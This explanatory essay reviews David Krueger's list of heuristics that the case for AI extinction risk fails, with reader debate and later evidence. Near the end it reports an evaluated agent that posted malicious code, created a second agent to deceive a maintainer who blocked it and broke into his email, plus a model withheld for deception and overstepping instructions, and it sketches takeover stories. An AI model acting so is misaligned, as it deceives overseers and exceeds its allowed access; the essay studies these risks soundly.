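# David Krueger's list of good heuristics that the case for AI existential risk fails

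## What does the post say, and why was it written?

"A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails" is a short post that David Krueger published in December 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making advanced AI do what people intend. Krueger's colleagues in machine learning build AI systems, and many of them dismissed the idea that such systems could one day escape human control and kill everyone. He was struck that they had mostly not examined the idea first. He thought they were wrong about the risk, but he wrote the post to explain why they might be partly right not to examine it.

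In 2019 Krueger was a PhD student in machine learning at the University of Montreal, where the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. He explains in the Future of Life Institute's profile *David Krueger* that he entered the field because he worried about what advanced AI would do to society.

### Deciding what deserves a hearing

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe, though Krueger uses the term only for extinction. His list is about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and end up controlling the future. It leaves aside people misusing AI, for example to build a weapon. He believed that many or most machine learning researchers already took that risk seriously.

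A heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging a claim quickly, without working through the argument for it. People use heuristics as a first-pass filter to decide whether a claim deserves any attention. A researcher who gave every alarming theory a fair hearing would never get any research done, because even rejecting an argument on its merits can take hours. Such a filter can work well and still throw out something true, since it doesn't establish whether the claim is correct. Krueger observed that the case for AI takeover fails many heuristics that he himself calls "powerful and accurate". He wrote that, at first glance, the people making that case can look like believers in a flat earth.

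He also mentions two errors that a busy person risks by listening too readily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, named one of them in his essay *Privileging the Hypothesis*. In his example, the police in a town of a million people have a murder and no clues, and a detective suggests investigating Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it. Nothing singles Snodgrass out from the other residents, but once the police start thinking about him, they will notice whatever fits. Yudkowsky also imagines a diamond in one of a billion boxes, where each piece of evidence halves the number of boxes it could be in. Narrowing the field to about ten boxes takes 27 pieces of evidence, and only 4 more give better than even odds of having the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed before a hypothesis is worth considering. A researcher who spends a week on AI takeover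 because of a film or a headline may not have that evidence.

The other error is giving in to a Pascal's mugging, a demand for action that rests on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome. Yudkowsky coined this name too, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected return is

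(1 / 10¹⁶) × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

against a cost of one. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet. Since the mugger could have named any number he liked, most people conclude that something has gone wrong, and they become wary of anyone who multiplies a remote possibility by a gigantic stake. Talk of human extinction sounds like that to many researchers. The comparison only holds if the probability really is tiny, though, and somebody who has not looked at the argument has nothing but a first impression to go on.

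### The eight heuristics

Krueger wrote the entries as things a skeptic might blurt out, and later said he would like to rephrase them as proper heuristics. The heuristic behind each one is fairly easy to infer.

Krueger's first heuristic, labeled "Outsiders not experts", concerns the people raising the alarm. His imagined skeptic has heard the worry only from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the talkative stranger on the bus. On a technical question, it is usually sensible to trust the people who do the technical work, because they know where the difficulties lie, and brilliance in physics or business does not give someone that knowledge. The rule is especially persuasive to machine learning researchers because the experts are their own colleagues. If none of those colleagues seems worried, the worry probably comes from not knowing the field.

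Another heuristic on the list is that Ludditism has a poor track record. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and the name now applies to anyone who resists new technology. Krueger's skeptic points out that people have predicted doom from each new technology, and that the world went on to get better. This argument takes the outside view, which judges a claim by how similar claims have fared and gives little weight to its details. The approach is attractive because a clever advocate can use details to mislead you. If nearly all past warnings of technological ruin proved false, a new one is unlikely at the outset to be true, however good it sounds.

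Krueger added "No concrete threat model" to the list after publishing the post. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about. Someone who predicts a disaster but can't describe a route to it gives the listener nothing to check, and often they can't describe one because none exists. The skeptic asks whether the best example the worriers can offer is really the paperclip maximizer, a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. The thought experiment illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal could go wrong, but it doesn't specify which system would do this, how it would get control of the factories, or why nobody would switch it off.

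The complaint that the idea comes straight out of science fiction is about its origin. Hollywood thought of killer machines before AI researchers did, and screenwriters pick premises that entertain. Everyone's ability to picture a machine uprising is therefore evidence of what sells tickets, but little evidence of what computers will do. The heuristic guards against the mistake in Yudkowsky's murder case, because fiction has drawn everyone's attention to one possibility, just as naming a suspect would.

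Krueger's next skeptic objects that the belief is not empirically testable. On this view, nothing could show it to be false, so it is a matter of faith, and beliefs of that sort have a bad record of matching reality. Machine learning is an experimental field where people settle arguments by running experiments and reporting the results, so a claim that nobody can test looks suspect. A commenter on the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought this might be the main source of disagreement among researchers, and described a conservative attitude to knowledge, on which abstract arguments cannot support strong conclusions without more directly relevant data. More recently, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the objection in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the matter, since they published it on the website of their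 company, Mechanize, in reply to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world.

"It's just too extreme" resembles the point about Luddites but applies to any subject, not only technology. The skeptic argues that extreme predictions mostly fail because reality tends to be more boring than the stories people tell about it. The skeptic admits that extreme changes do happen, but says hardly anyone predicts them. So even someone who expects an enormous upheaval could doubt a forecaster who claims to know which one it will be.

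The next objection comes from personal experience. The systems that the skeptic trains are "dumb as doorknobs", so the skeptic sees no reason to believe that they will outwit their makers within a few years, when those makers control the hardware the systems run on. This combines a claim about how capable AI is with a claim about who can switch it off, and someone could give up the first while keeping the second. The objection is plausible because hands-on knowledge is normally more reliable than speculation, and a person who spends all day watching a system fail has evidence that a newspaper columnist lacks.

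The list closes with "It's too far off". The argument is that the future is hard to predict and any problems that advanced AI brings will surprise us anyway, so it makes sense to wait until the threats are specific enough to work on. A researcher could accept everything else in the case for AI risk and still hold this view, because it concerns when to start work. The view also fitted what the field expected at the time. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences, mostly in September and October 2019. They asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060, four decades away.

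Krueger called the list incomplete and asked for additions. One reader suggested adding that worrying about AI takeover is weird, and that most people can be only so weird before it hurts them socially. That suggestion sometimes appears alongside the list but is not one of Krueger's eight heuristics.

### What Krueger himself thought

Krueger is not a skeptic, although the title can make him sound like one. He says that he wrote the descriptions from the viewpoint of someone with very limited exposure to the ideas, and that many of these reactions show serious misunderstandings. Some of the misunderstandings are about what people who work on the risk believe. Others are about facts, and he gives two: a number of experts had voiced concern, and a significant part of the research community seemed to find such concerns at least somewhat plausible and important.

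Survey data from the time partly support Krueger's view of the machine learning community. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 machine learning researchers. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on minimizing AI's risks more priority than it had, and 12% wanted less. The median respondent thought there was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". These answers show that concern about AI was respectable, but not how many respondents feared a takeover, because the question about long-run effects covered every way such machines might lead to disaster, including misuse.

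Krueger thinks researchers' duty to consider the argument for AI existential risk depends on how they encounter it. They should not refuse to consider it when someone they respect or know personally presents a well-made case, but he is ambivalent about whether those who have seen only "a few headlines about Elon" have any such duty. This distinction follows from treating heuristics as a filter, since a trusted colleague's judgment is some evidence that the argument is worth their time and a headline is hardly any. Superhuman AI seems to him so obviously important and fascinating that he struggles to see how anyone avoids thinking about it, though he admits that he is unusually curious, or perhaps just easily distracted.

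### The companion post

Krueger published the list so that he could link to it from another post, *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk*, in which he describes his attempts to make the case for AI existential risk in person. He estimated that he had spent 100 to 400 hours discussing the subject with machine learning researchers during his master's degree and PhD.

Some researchers misunderstood the central claims, believing, for example, that the case depends on advanced AI arriving soon or on its going from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. Some had never met the basic arguments. Others had a different philosophy. They were unwilling to reason with probabilities and expected value, cared little about future lives, or assumed without much thought that "real problems" today must always come before hypothetical ones. Krueger also suspected, with less confidence,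 that researchers underestimated how many of their peers were concerned. He thought that underlying all these reasons was a tendency to reject the idea outright because it failed so many useful heuristics. People treated it as a Pascal's mugging, and a common attitude was that takeover had a "0+epsilon" chance of happening, or negligibly more than zero.

This is one person's impression, and it doesn't quite fit the survey data. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median researcher gave the "extremely bad" outcome a 2% probability, which is lower than in 2016 but well above epsilon. The two can be reconciled, since the survey question covered more than takeover and only about a fifth of the people contacted replied. People who dismiss an idea in conversation may also be less dismissive when they have to put a percentage on it in a survey.

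To get past the outright rejection, Krueger tried to claim less. He emphasized how unpredictable the future is and said almost nothing about his own estimate of the risk. He reports that this approach worked well. He reduced the case to three claims, the most important being that developing advanced AI raises the risk of human extinction by a non-trivial amount, for instance 1%.

He offers three grounds for it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, as when a school judged on exam results drills its pupils for the exam. Developers have to train AI systems on some measurable stand-in for what they want, and the harder a system optimizes for the stand-in, the further the result can drift from what they intended. Instrumental convergence, which Krueger lists as "instrumental goals", is the argument that agents with very different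 goals would seek some of the same means. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system could compete with people for resources or resist correction without hating anyone. His third ground is that safety and performance trade off against each other. Confining a system limits both the damage it can do and its usefulness. Developers in a hurry will be tempted to give it free rein instead, which means relying on it to have the right goals, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it will.

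The argument assumes that advanced AI would have goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, starts with this assumption when she sets out the standard case to look for weaknesses in it. She reasons that goal-directed behavior is economically valuable and that training may produce it unintentionally.

Krueger's other two claims concern what to do. The first is that reducing the risk requires progress on learning how to build safe systems, on becoming justifiably confident that we know how, and on coordinating globally to stop people from building unsafe ones. The second is that this work is an ethical priority because it is high-impact, neglected, and tractable, though hard.

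Krueger tried out the outline at an "unconference", a meeting where participants set the agenda. About thirty people expressed interest in the session but three came, so he admits that he learned little about how well the presentation works. The phrase "ethical priority" alarmed people until he explained that he meant it in the same sense that combating climate change is an ethical priority. The claim about extinction risk had the least support. His listeners could follow the reasons for concern without concluding that there was a real chance of everyone dying, and Krueger found it hard to make that connection quickly.

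Commenters on the post also debated the 1% figure. One objected that even people with excellent forecasting records cannot tell 1% from 0.1%, and accused Krueger of working out how to convince others when he should be checking whether he was right. Krueger answered that he had meant more than 1% and had included a number only to show roughly what "non-trivial" meant. He said he wanted to find a small set of beliefs to focus discussion on and an honest way of arguing for them. Another commenter replied that any probability in the disputed range, which ran down to 0.00001%, would justify more research given what is at stake. That may be true, but this kind of argument reminds skeptics of Pascal's wallet, and Krueger claimed at least 1% so that he would not need it.

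Krueger's three listeners seem to have wanted a concrete scenario. He names the lack of a highly plausible one as a key sticking point, and he later added the same complaint to his list as "No concrete threat model".

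## How did readers respond to the list?

Readers responded to *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* on the Alignment Forum, its companion site LessWrong, and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. Several already worked on AI safety, so their replies are poor evidence of how Krueger's skeptical colleagues would have responded.

### Heuristics that keep their force

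Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, and posted its entry on Krueger's list as a comment. He knew the case for AI risk well, yet he found six of the eight heuristics "quite compelling". These six, which made him more skeptical, were about Ludditism, the missing threat model, testability, extremeness, personal experience and the distance of the danger.

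He left out the complaints about outsiders and science fiction. Both concern where the worry comes from, and anyone who studies the subject soon learns more about that, but studying it doesn't change the poor record of past doomsayers.

Shah thought the argument for AI risk had gaps, so the outside view could still count after a person had examined it, as it would not if the argument were conclusive. In another edition of the newsletter, he put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. He said most of his optimism came from the general considerations that there would be warning signs, which machine learning researchers would not ignore, and that the arguments for the risk were not watertight. His estimate still leaves a risk of up to 10%, far more than the "0+epsilon"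 that Krueger kept hearing, so a person can give the heuristics some weight and still work on the problem.

Shah also used a first-pass filter of his own. A commenter on that edition described how one enormous computation might happen to produce an AI with human-level abilities. Shah replied that, because his time was limited, he wanted some positive reason to think a scenario likely before worrying about it. Otherwise, he said, people might as well start building a tower to the moon, in case they live in a simulation whose operators will shut it off if they don't.

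Flo, who summarized the list for the newsletter, had once been critical of AI risk for similar reasons. Flo advised people to frame their pitches so that they don't trigger the heuristics. Flo still welcomed criticism, but thought it was far more helpful from people who had engaged with the arguments.

Shah's opinion makes this advice a little harder to defend. If the heuristics are evidence, a pitch that keeps the listener from thinking of them leaves out something the listener should weigh. The advice is easier to defend when a heuristic depends on a factual mistake, such as the belief that no expert is worried, because the speaker is then only correcting the mistake early.

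### The complaint about straw men

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, was much less happy with the list. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where another reader had posted a copy of Krueger's text, he objected that some of the "good heuristics" were deliberate straw men, weak versions of a position that are easy to reject. For instance, the first entry assumes that only outsiders were talking about the risk, which Krueger did not believe. Irving said a post about good heuristics should try to make the arguments good. He called himself one of the more senior safety researchers and said posts like this mostly put him off joining the discussion.

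Another commenter agreed, and distinguished heuristics that reflect a real difficulty in finding the truth from those that are irrelevant or come from a misunderstanding. The commenter thought the list treated every heuristic as a misunderstanding and came close to mocking them, when it could have linked to explanations of what was wrong with each.

The commenter's example was "It's not empirically testable", which contains two thoughts. One is that good work is much easier when you can try something, soon see whether it worked, and adjust. If humanity gets only one chance to handle an AI takeover and has no clear theory of how to do it, nobody can learn by trial and error. This was the main reason the commenter had stayed out of AI safety for years. The commenter was eventually persuaded that the work was worth doing anyway, but still considered the lack of feedback a major challenge.

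The other thought is that people should "only trust claims that have been empirically verified". This fails when a claim is about the future or when testing it would be disastrous. The commenter borrowed an example from the Book of Exodus, in which families mark their doors with lamb's blood so that their firstborn will survive the night. A parent who hears this advice in the evening has to decide whether to follow it before learning whether it works, so waiting for verification amounts to ignoring it. Ignoring such warnings is sensible if nobody can tell good ones from bad ones in advance, since there are many bad ones. But if careful thought helps even modestly in telling them apart, people who follow this policy lose that benefit.

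The disagreement is therefore about whether argument can provide such an edge, and it continues. When a reader reposted the 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues on the same forum, someone objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count and linked to a page on "logical rudeness", roughly the habit of arguing in ways that avoid answering the other side. But even if the demand is rude, the objector still has to show that abstract reasoning about AI is reliable enough to act on.

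Irving confirmed that the mocking was what bothered him. He added that the wording could leave people on both sides feeling justified, with no desire to talk further. The first entry shows how this could happen. Someone who worries about AI reads that only people like Elon Musk are concerned, knows this is false, and concludes that skeptics have no good arguments. A skeptic corrects the same line to "some experts are concerned, but most of the ones I know are not, and I trust them" and concludes that the heuristic is sound, so neither reader has seen the other's best argument or been given a reason to look for it.

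The reader who had copied the list to the forum shared Irving's annoyance at the word "good" and had kept it only because it was in Krueger's title. This reader partly defended the list, arguing that many people do hold the beliefs that the straw men express and that a simple version of each heuristic makes the whole list easier to remember. But the reader also thought Krueger could have kept the entries simple with less distortion.

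Krueger had already seen part of the problem, and said that the rephrased entries should have "the type signature of 'heuristic'". In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input a function takes and output it returns. A heuristic takes in any claim and returns a quick verdict, whereas "this concern is being voiced exclusively by non-experts" is a statement about one particular claim. Rewritten as a heuristic, it might read "be skeptical of a technical warning that comes only from people outside the field". Hardly anyone would call that a straw man. The rewrite also separates the rule, which is reasonable, from the question of whether experts have raised the alarm, which anyone can check.

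### Could the list mislead people?

One commenter found the list interesting and potentially useful but thought its title, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, was risky. The entries also read as statements of fact, and Krueger's warning that many of them involve serious misunderstandings comes after the last one.

The commenter supported this worry with two findings from psychological research. The first is the continued influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from information they once believed even when they clearly remember that it was corrected. Warning people at the outset with a detailed explanation of the effect made them rely less on the outdated information. A general reminder that facts are not always checked before publication helped less. Combining the detailed warning with a plausible alternative explanation for the retracted information reduced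 the effect further but did not eliminate it. The second finding is that headlines emphasizing a secondary point in an article affect what readers remember and infer, partly because readers struggle to revise a first impression.

The commenter suggested changing the title to "A list of heuristics that suggest the case for AI x-risk is weak" and either beginning each entry with words such as "Some people may believe that" or putting it in quotation marks. The commenter also suggested that Krueger move his caveat above the list and add notes under the most disputable entries, for example that several AI experts had voiced concern about major catastrophes, although there was no consensus.

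The research suggests that some of these edits would work better than others. A caveat at the top resembles the specific warning, and a note under a particular entry resembles the alternative explanation, both of which worked comparatively well. Starting every entry with "Some people may believe" is closer to the general reminder. The comparison is loose because the experiments dealt with information that turned out to be wrong, and only a few of Krueger's entries depend on a plain factual error. The same commenter singled out one of these, the claim that Hollywood came up with the worry, as incorrect.

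The commenter expected little harm, since readers of these sites tend to be well informed, and did not want every heuristic to sound deeply flawed. The commenter thought several were good and probably should make people at least somewhat less concerned about AI. Irving wanted the arguments made stronger, while these edits would mark them as doubtful. Krueger could do both by stating each heuristic at full strength and correcting the facts in a note beneath it.

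### Which experts to name

Krueger had asked readers for a better reference for the claim that experts are concerned, and felt that one should exist by then. One candidate was *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Dafoe and Russell (2016) wrote that many prominent AI experts had recognized the possibility of such a risk, and pointed out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the underlying problem clearly in 1960.

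One commenter suggested the Asilomar principles, AI guidelines that many leading researchers had signed. Five of the principles relate to existential risk or to AI with general, human-level abilities. The commenter admitted that the wording was too mild to show that the signatories were worried, but thought it showed how much a person could say about the risk while staying in the mainstream.

Another commenter had helped to compile a list of concerned researchers in 2016, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They did this partly because they were dissatisfied with someone else's earlier list, which included Richard Sutton, who considers worrying about AI risk "carbon chauvinism", a prejudice in favor of carbon-based life. By the time of Krueger's post, the commenter no longer thought that names alone were very useful. They thought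 it would be better to set out what each person believes and why, do the same for equally prominent computer scientists who find the worry silly, and let readers judge who has the better reasons.

A third suggestion was to name only Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The commenter who made it had found one example enough in casual conversation. With people outside machine learning, who don't know today's leading researchers, the commenter sometimes added Wiener, Alan Turing or Marvin Minsky.

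But someone else in the thread had talked to people who "shot down a long list of concerned experts". *Diary of a Doomer*, a first-person account of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, explains how people could dismiss even Russell, who co-wrote the main AI textbook. People in the author's part of the field wrote him off as a researcher in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning.

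It is reasonable to ask whether an expert has the right expertise, since a person can know a great deal about older methods and little about neural networks. But if the skeptic finds a new reason to disqualify each name, no list could count against the heuristic. A one-sided list is also weak evidence in itself, because for almost any view, any large field contains a dozen prominent people who hold it. The compiler of the 2016 list proposed setting out the reasons on both sides, which avoids this problem.

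Better-known people did later voice concern about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that two of the three pioneers known as the "godfathers of A.I." saw the technology as a potential source of humanity's downfall. A skeptic using Krueger's heuristics could no longer call the people who were worried outsiders, but could still point to disagreement among experts, because the same article described others who played down the danger.

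### Suggested additions

One reader suggested another heuristic, "AI being x-risky makes me the bad guy". A researcher's job provides an income, social standing and much of what makes life meaningful. If the work endangers everyone, the researcher must either give it up or stop feeling like a good person, and dismissing the argument is an easy way to avoid that choice. The reader recognized this as a kind of motivated reasoning but thought describing the exact mechanism would help people address it.

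One reader replied that a motive for doubting the risk did not belong on a list of *good* heuristics. The reply is correct, because a heuristic gives some reason to doubt a claim, while a motive only explains why someone might want to doubt it. It is also easy to find motives for believing in the risk, such as the flattering thought that you are helping to save the world. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer blames "self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning" for much of that belief, along with misleading language and a habit of starting from unjustified probabilities.

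The self-image explanation matters more for how people talk to researchers. If it is right, accusing researchers of wrongdoing makes it harder for them to agree. A later forum comment, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, recommends making such accusations against people who work in the industry. The commenter argues that nobody will believe people who warn of extinction but refuse to condemn those causing the danger. Neither side offers data, though the alarm Krueger caused with the phrase "ethical priority" suggests that researchers are sensitive to moral criticism.

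The reader who made the proposal about weirdness thought that most people have few "weirdness points" because they have low status or little openness to new ideas. This explains why a researcher might keep quiet about AI takeover, or avoid the subject, but the social embarrassment doesn't make the idea less likely to be true.

How weird the case sounds also depends on who makes it. The blog Slate Star Codex, in its *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's *Human Compatible*, marveled that the book made the risk "not sound weird". The reviewer could imagine his mother nodding along, reassured that a famous professor must know what he was talking about. Sounding normal has drawbacks too, according to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. It reports that politicians took a bill to be an attempt by established companies to shut out competitors, and had not grasped that it was about extinction.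 It calls this understandable, since people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reporting requirements.

One reader suggested the rule that a healthy person does not worry about things that are extremely unlikely, that nobody can predict, or that nobody can do anything about. Krueger's list already covers the first two reasons. The third is a separate reason not to worry, and it could apply even to someone who accepted that the danger was real.

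Another commenter was skeptical because people who model AI risk have not agreed on basic assumptions about computation, grounded in physics. This is a heuristic, unlike the points about self-image and weirdness. When specialists start from incompatible premises, most of their models must be wrong somewhere, and an outsider has little basis for picking the right one. But the heuristic counts against any particular model, including one on which everything turns out fine, so it is a better reason to be uncertain about AI takeover than to dismiss it.

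## Are the heuristics sound, and does the case for AI risk still fail them?

Krueger's title claims that the heuristics are good and that the case for AI existential risk fails them. Either claim could be true without the other. A case that failed a heuristic in 2019 may also pass it now because the facts have changed.

### How a reliable filter can miss real dangers

In an invented example, a busy researcher hears 1,000 alarming claims, of which 10 are true. The researcher's filter rejects 891 of the 990 false claims and 6 of the 10 true ones. Of the 897 rejected claims, 99.3% are false, so the researcher can be confident about any particular rejection. The filter leaves only 103 claims to read, but it has rejected most of the true ones.

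This filter rejects 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones. Of the claims it rejects, 99.3% are false, mainly because 99% of all the claims were false to begin with. A rejection lowers the chance that a claim is true only from 1% to about 0.7%, so it is a fair reason to read something else first but weak evidence that the claim is wrong.

The six misses matter more if other researchers use the same filter. One researcher with this filter does little harm if colleagues use different ones, because somebody will probably read what the first one rejected. If a whole field uses it, nobody reads the six. Krueger feared something close to this, since so many of the researchers he talked to had dismissed AI existential risk in the same way.

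How much worse it is to fail eight rules than one depends on how much the rules overlap. If each rule carried as much evidence as the invented filter and the verdicts were independent, failing all eight would cut the chance that a claim is true from 1% to about 0.04%. If all eight verdicts reflected the same underlying fact, the chance would be about 0.7%, the same as after failing one. Krueger's rules overlap a good deal. Failed warnings about technology make up a large part of the record of failed extreme predictions. A technology nobody has built yet is bound to be hard to test, hard to describe step by step and outside everyone's experience, so those complaints partly repeat one another.

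### Who thought of the danger, and who believes in it now

Two of the entries rest on facts that anyone can check. One is the claim that Hollywood came up with the worry. A commenter on *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* countered it by quoting I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good apparently wrote in 1959 that a runaway growth in machine intelligence could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." Researchers who try to give AI systems the right goals would still describe their task similarly.

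Fiction raised the idea before researchers did. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers wipe out humanity. But whether researchers have their own reasons for concern matters more than who came first. The heuristic of distrusting ideas from fiction has a sensible version. People seldom hear about a bad idea unless something else, such as a good film, spreads it, so among the ideas they have heard of, those from fiction are more likely to be bad. This effect is much weaker when an idea also reaches them through specialists.

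The claim that only outsiders worry about AI risk was false in 2019 and is harder to believe now. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto from November 9 to 11, 2026 (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*). He told the audience that he and his peers had always assumed smarter-than-human networks would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

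The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI systems on people's ratings of their answers and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano meant AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

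None of these figures is a probability of extinction. Christiano thinks it's reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he would count the end of human self-determination as a disaster even if everyone lived.

AI companies have also voiced concern. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman give human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A skeptic may suspect that a company gains from talking about how powerful its products will be. That suspicion applies less to Christiano, who wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He admits that few people share this view. Surveys are needed to show how experts divide, but the heuristic about outsiders no longer applies.

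### What has changed in the technology

In 2019 a researcher could honestly call the systems in the lab "dumb as doorknobs". On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Constantin reports that Christiano was also impressed by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Hands-on experience is still good evidence, but it now counts against the skeptic's view of what AI systems can do.

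The other half of that heuristic is that the makers control the hardware. They do, but not very securely. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. A break-in is a different danger from an AI takeover, but a company that cannot keep out unskilled intruders may also struggle to contain an AI that is expert at finding security flaws.

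Christiano gave his Toronto audience an example of a system working around people. According to Field, the UK government's AI Security Institute was evaluating an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) built on Anthropic's Claude. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer blocked it, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

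This behavior is relevant to the argument that we should wait because the danger is too far off. The researchers surveyed in 2019 were thinking in terms of decades, while Christiano now sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He could be badly wrong about the date, but Krueger's skeptic wanted to wait only until the threats were specific enough to work on, and developers now find specific faults in their models.

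OpenAI found such faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It scrapped the release in September after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them, as Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

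OpenAI's test results weaken the complaint that nobody can test the case for AI risk. If Goodhart's law affects AI training as Krueger argued, capable systems should sometimes deceive people or exceed their instructions. The tests found both problems, though they could have found neither. This only modestly supports one step of the argument, because a skeptic might also expect new products to have faults.

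Nobody can test extinction itself in this way, because developers run their tests while they are in control, and the danger arises when they are not. A deceptive model might also behave well because it recognizes a test, so good results would be only weak evidence that it is safe. To cause extinction, a model known to deceive people would still have to gain enormous power, defeat every attempt to stop it and do something that killed everyone, and lying in a test does not show that it would do any of these things.

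The episode also gives optimists some encouragement. Shah had counted on researchers to heed warning signs, and here they noticed one and the company gave up a planned release because of it.

The complaint about missing threat models has also lost some force. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask how AI could cause extinction. They sort all events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans by who intended the killing, which could be states, institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. They write a story for each of these five possibilities.

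Two of the stories resemble the takeover Krueger had in mind. In one, nobody intends harm. Robots become the main workers and consumers and gain political rights. Eventually, solar panels become a more profitable use of land than crops, and most of the remaining people starve. In the other, an AI that runs a social media platform realizes that people could shut it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, obtains the code of a more general system, and uses that system to seize the internet and many of the world's robots. The two systems eventually build an economy that does not need people and harvest them for materials.

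The second story supplies the details that the paperclip thought experiment lacks. But the five categories cover every case only because either someone meant to kill or no one did, so their completeness is no evidence that any of them is likely. Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities and attach no probabilities to them. Skeptics who asked for a route to disaster now have several, but those who wanted a highly plausible one, as Krueger's three listeners seem to have done, may still be unsatisfied. Anyone making the case faces a dilemma, because a vague account fails this heuristic and a detailed one, with a robot carrying a bag of cash, sounds like science fiction.

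### Failed predictions of doom

The heuristics about Ludditism and extremeness rely on the record of past predictions, which new AI results do not change. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is a skeptic's history of that record. In the early 1930s Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through attacks from the air. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation within the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added predictions of exhausted resources and a poisoned environment. Baldwin's mistake is especially good evidence for the heuristic about extremeness, because he was right that bombers would destroy cities but wrong that the war would end European civilization. The essayist estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population,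 about the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier.

The history does not support everything Krueger's skeptic assumes. The essayist finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution and dates the first such fear to after the First World War, so people have not predicted doom from each new technology. Some predictions remain untested, since nobody has fought the large nuclear war that people thought would end civilization. Other dangers shrank because people acted on warnings, which can look like false alarms afterward. The essayist notes that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s.

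No one would be left to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true, so people will always find that past predictions of it were wrong. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of other disasters, however. People would certainly have noticed if the famines of the 1970s had killed as many as Ehrlich expected.

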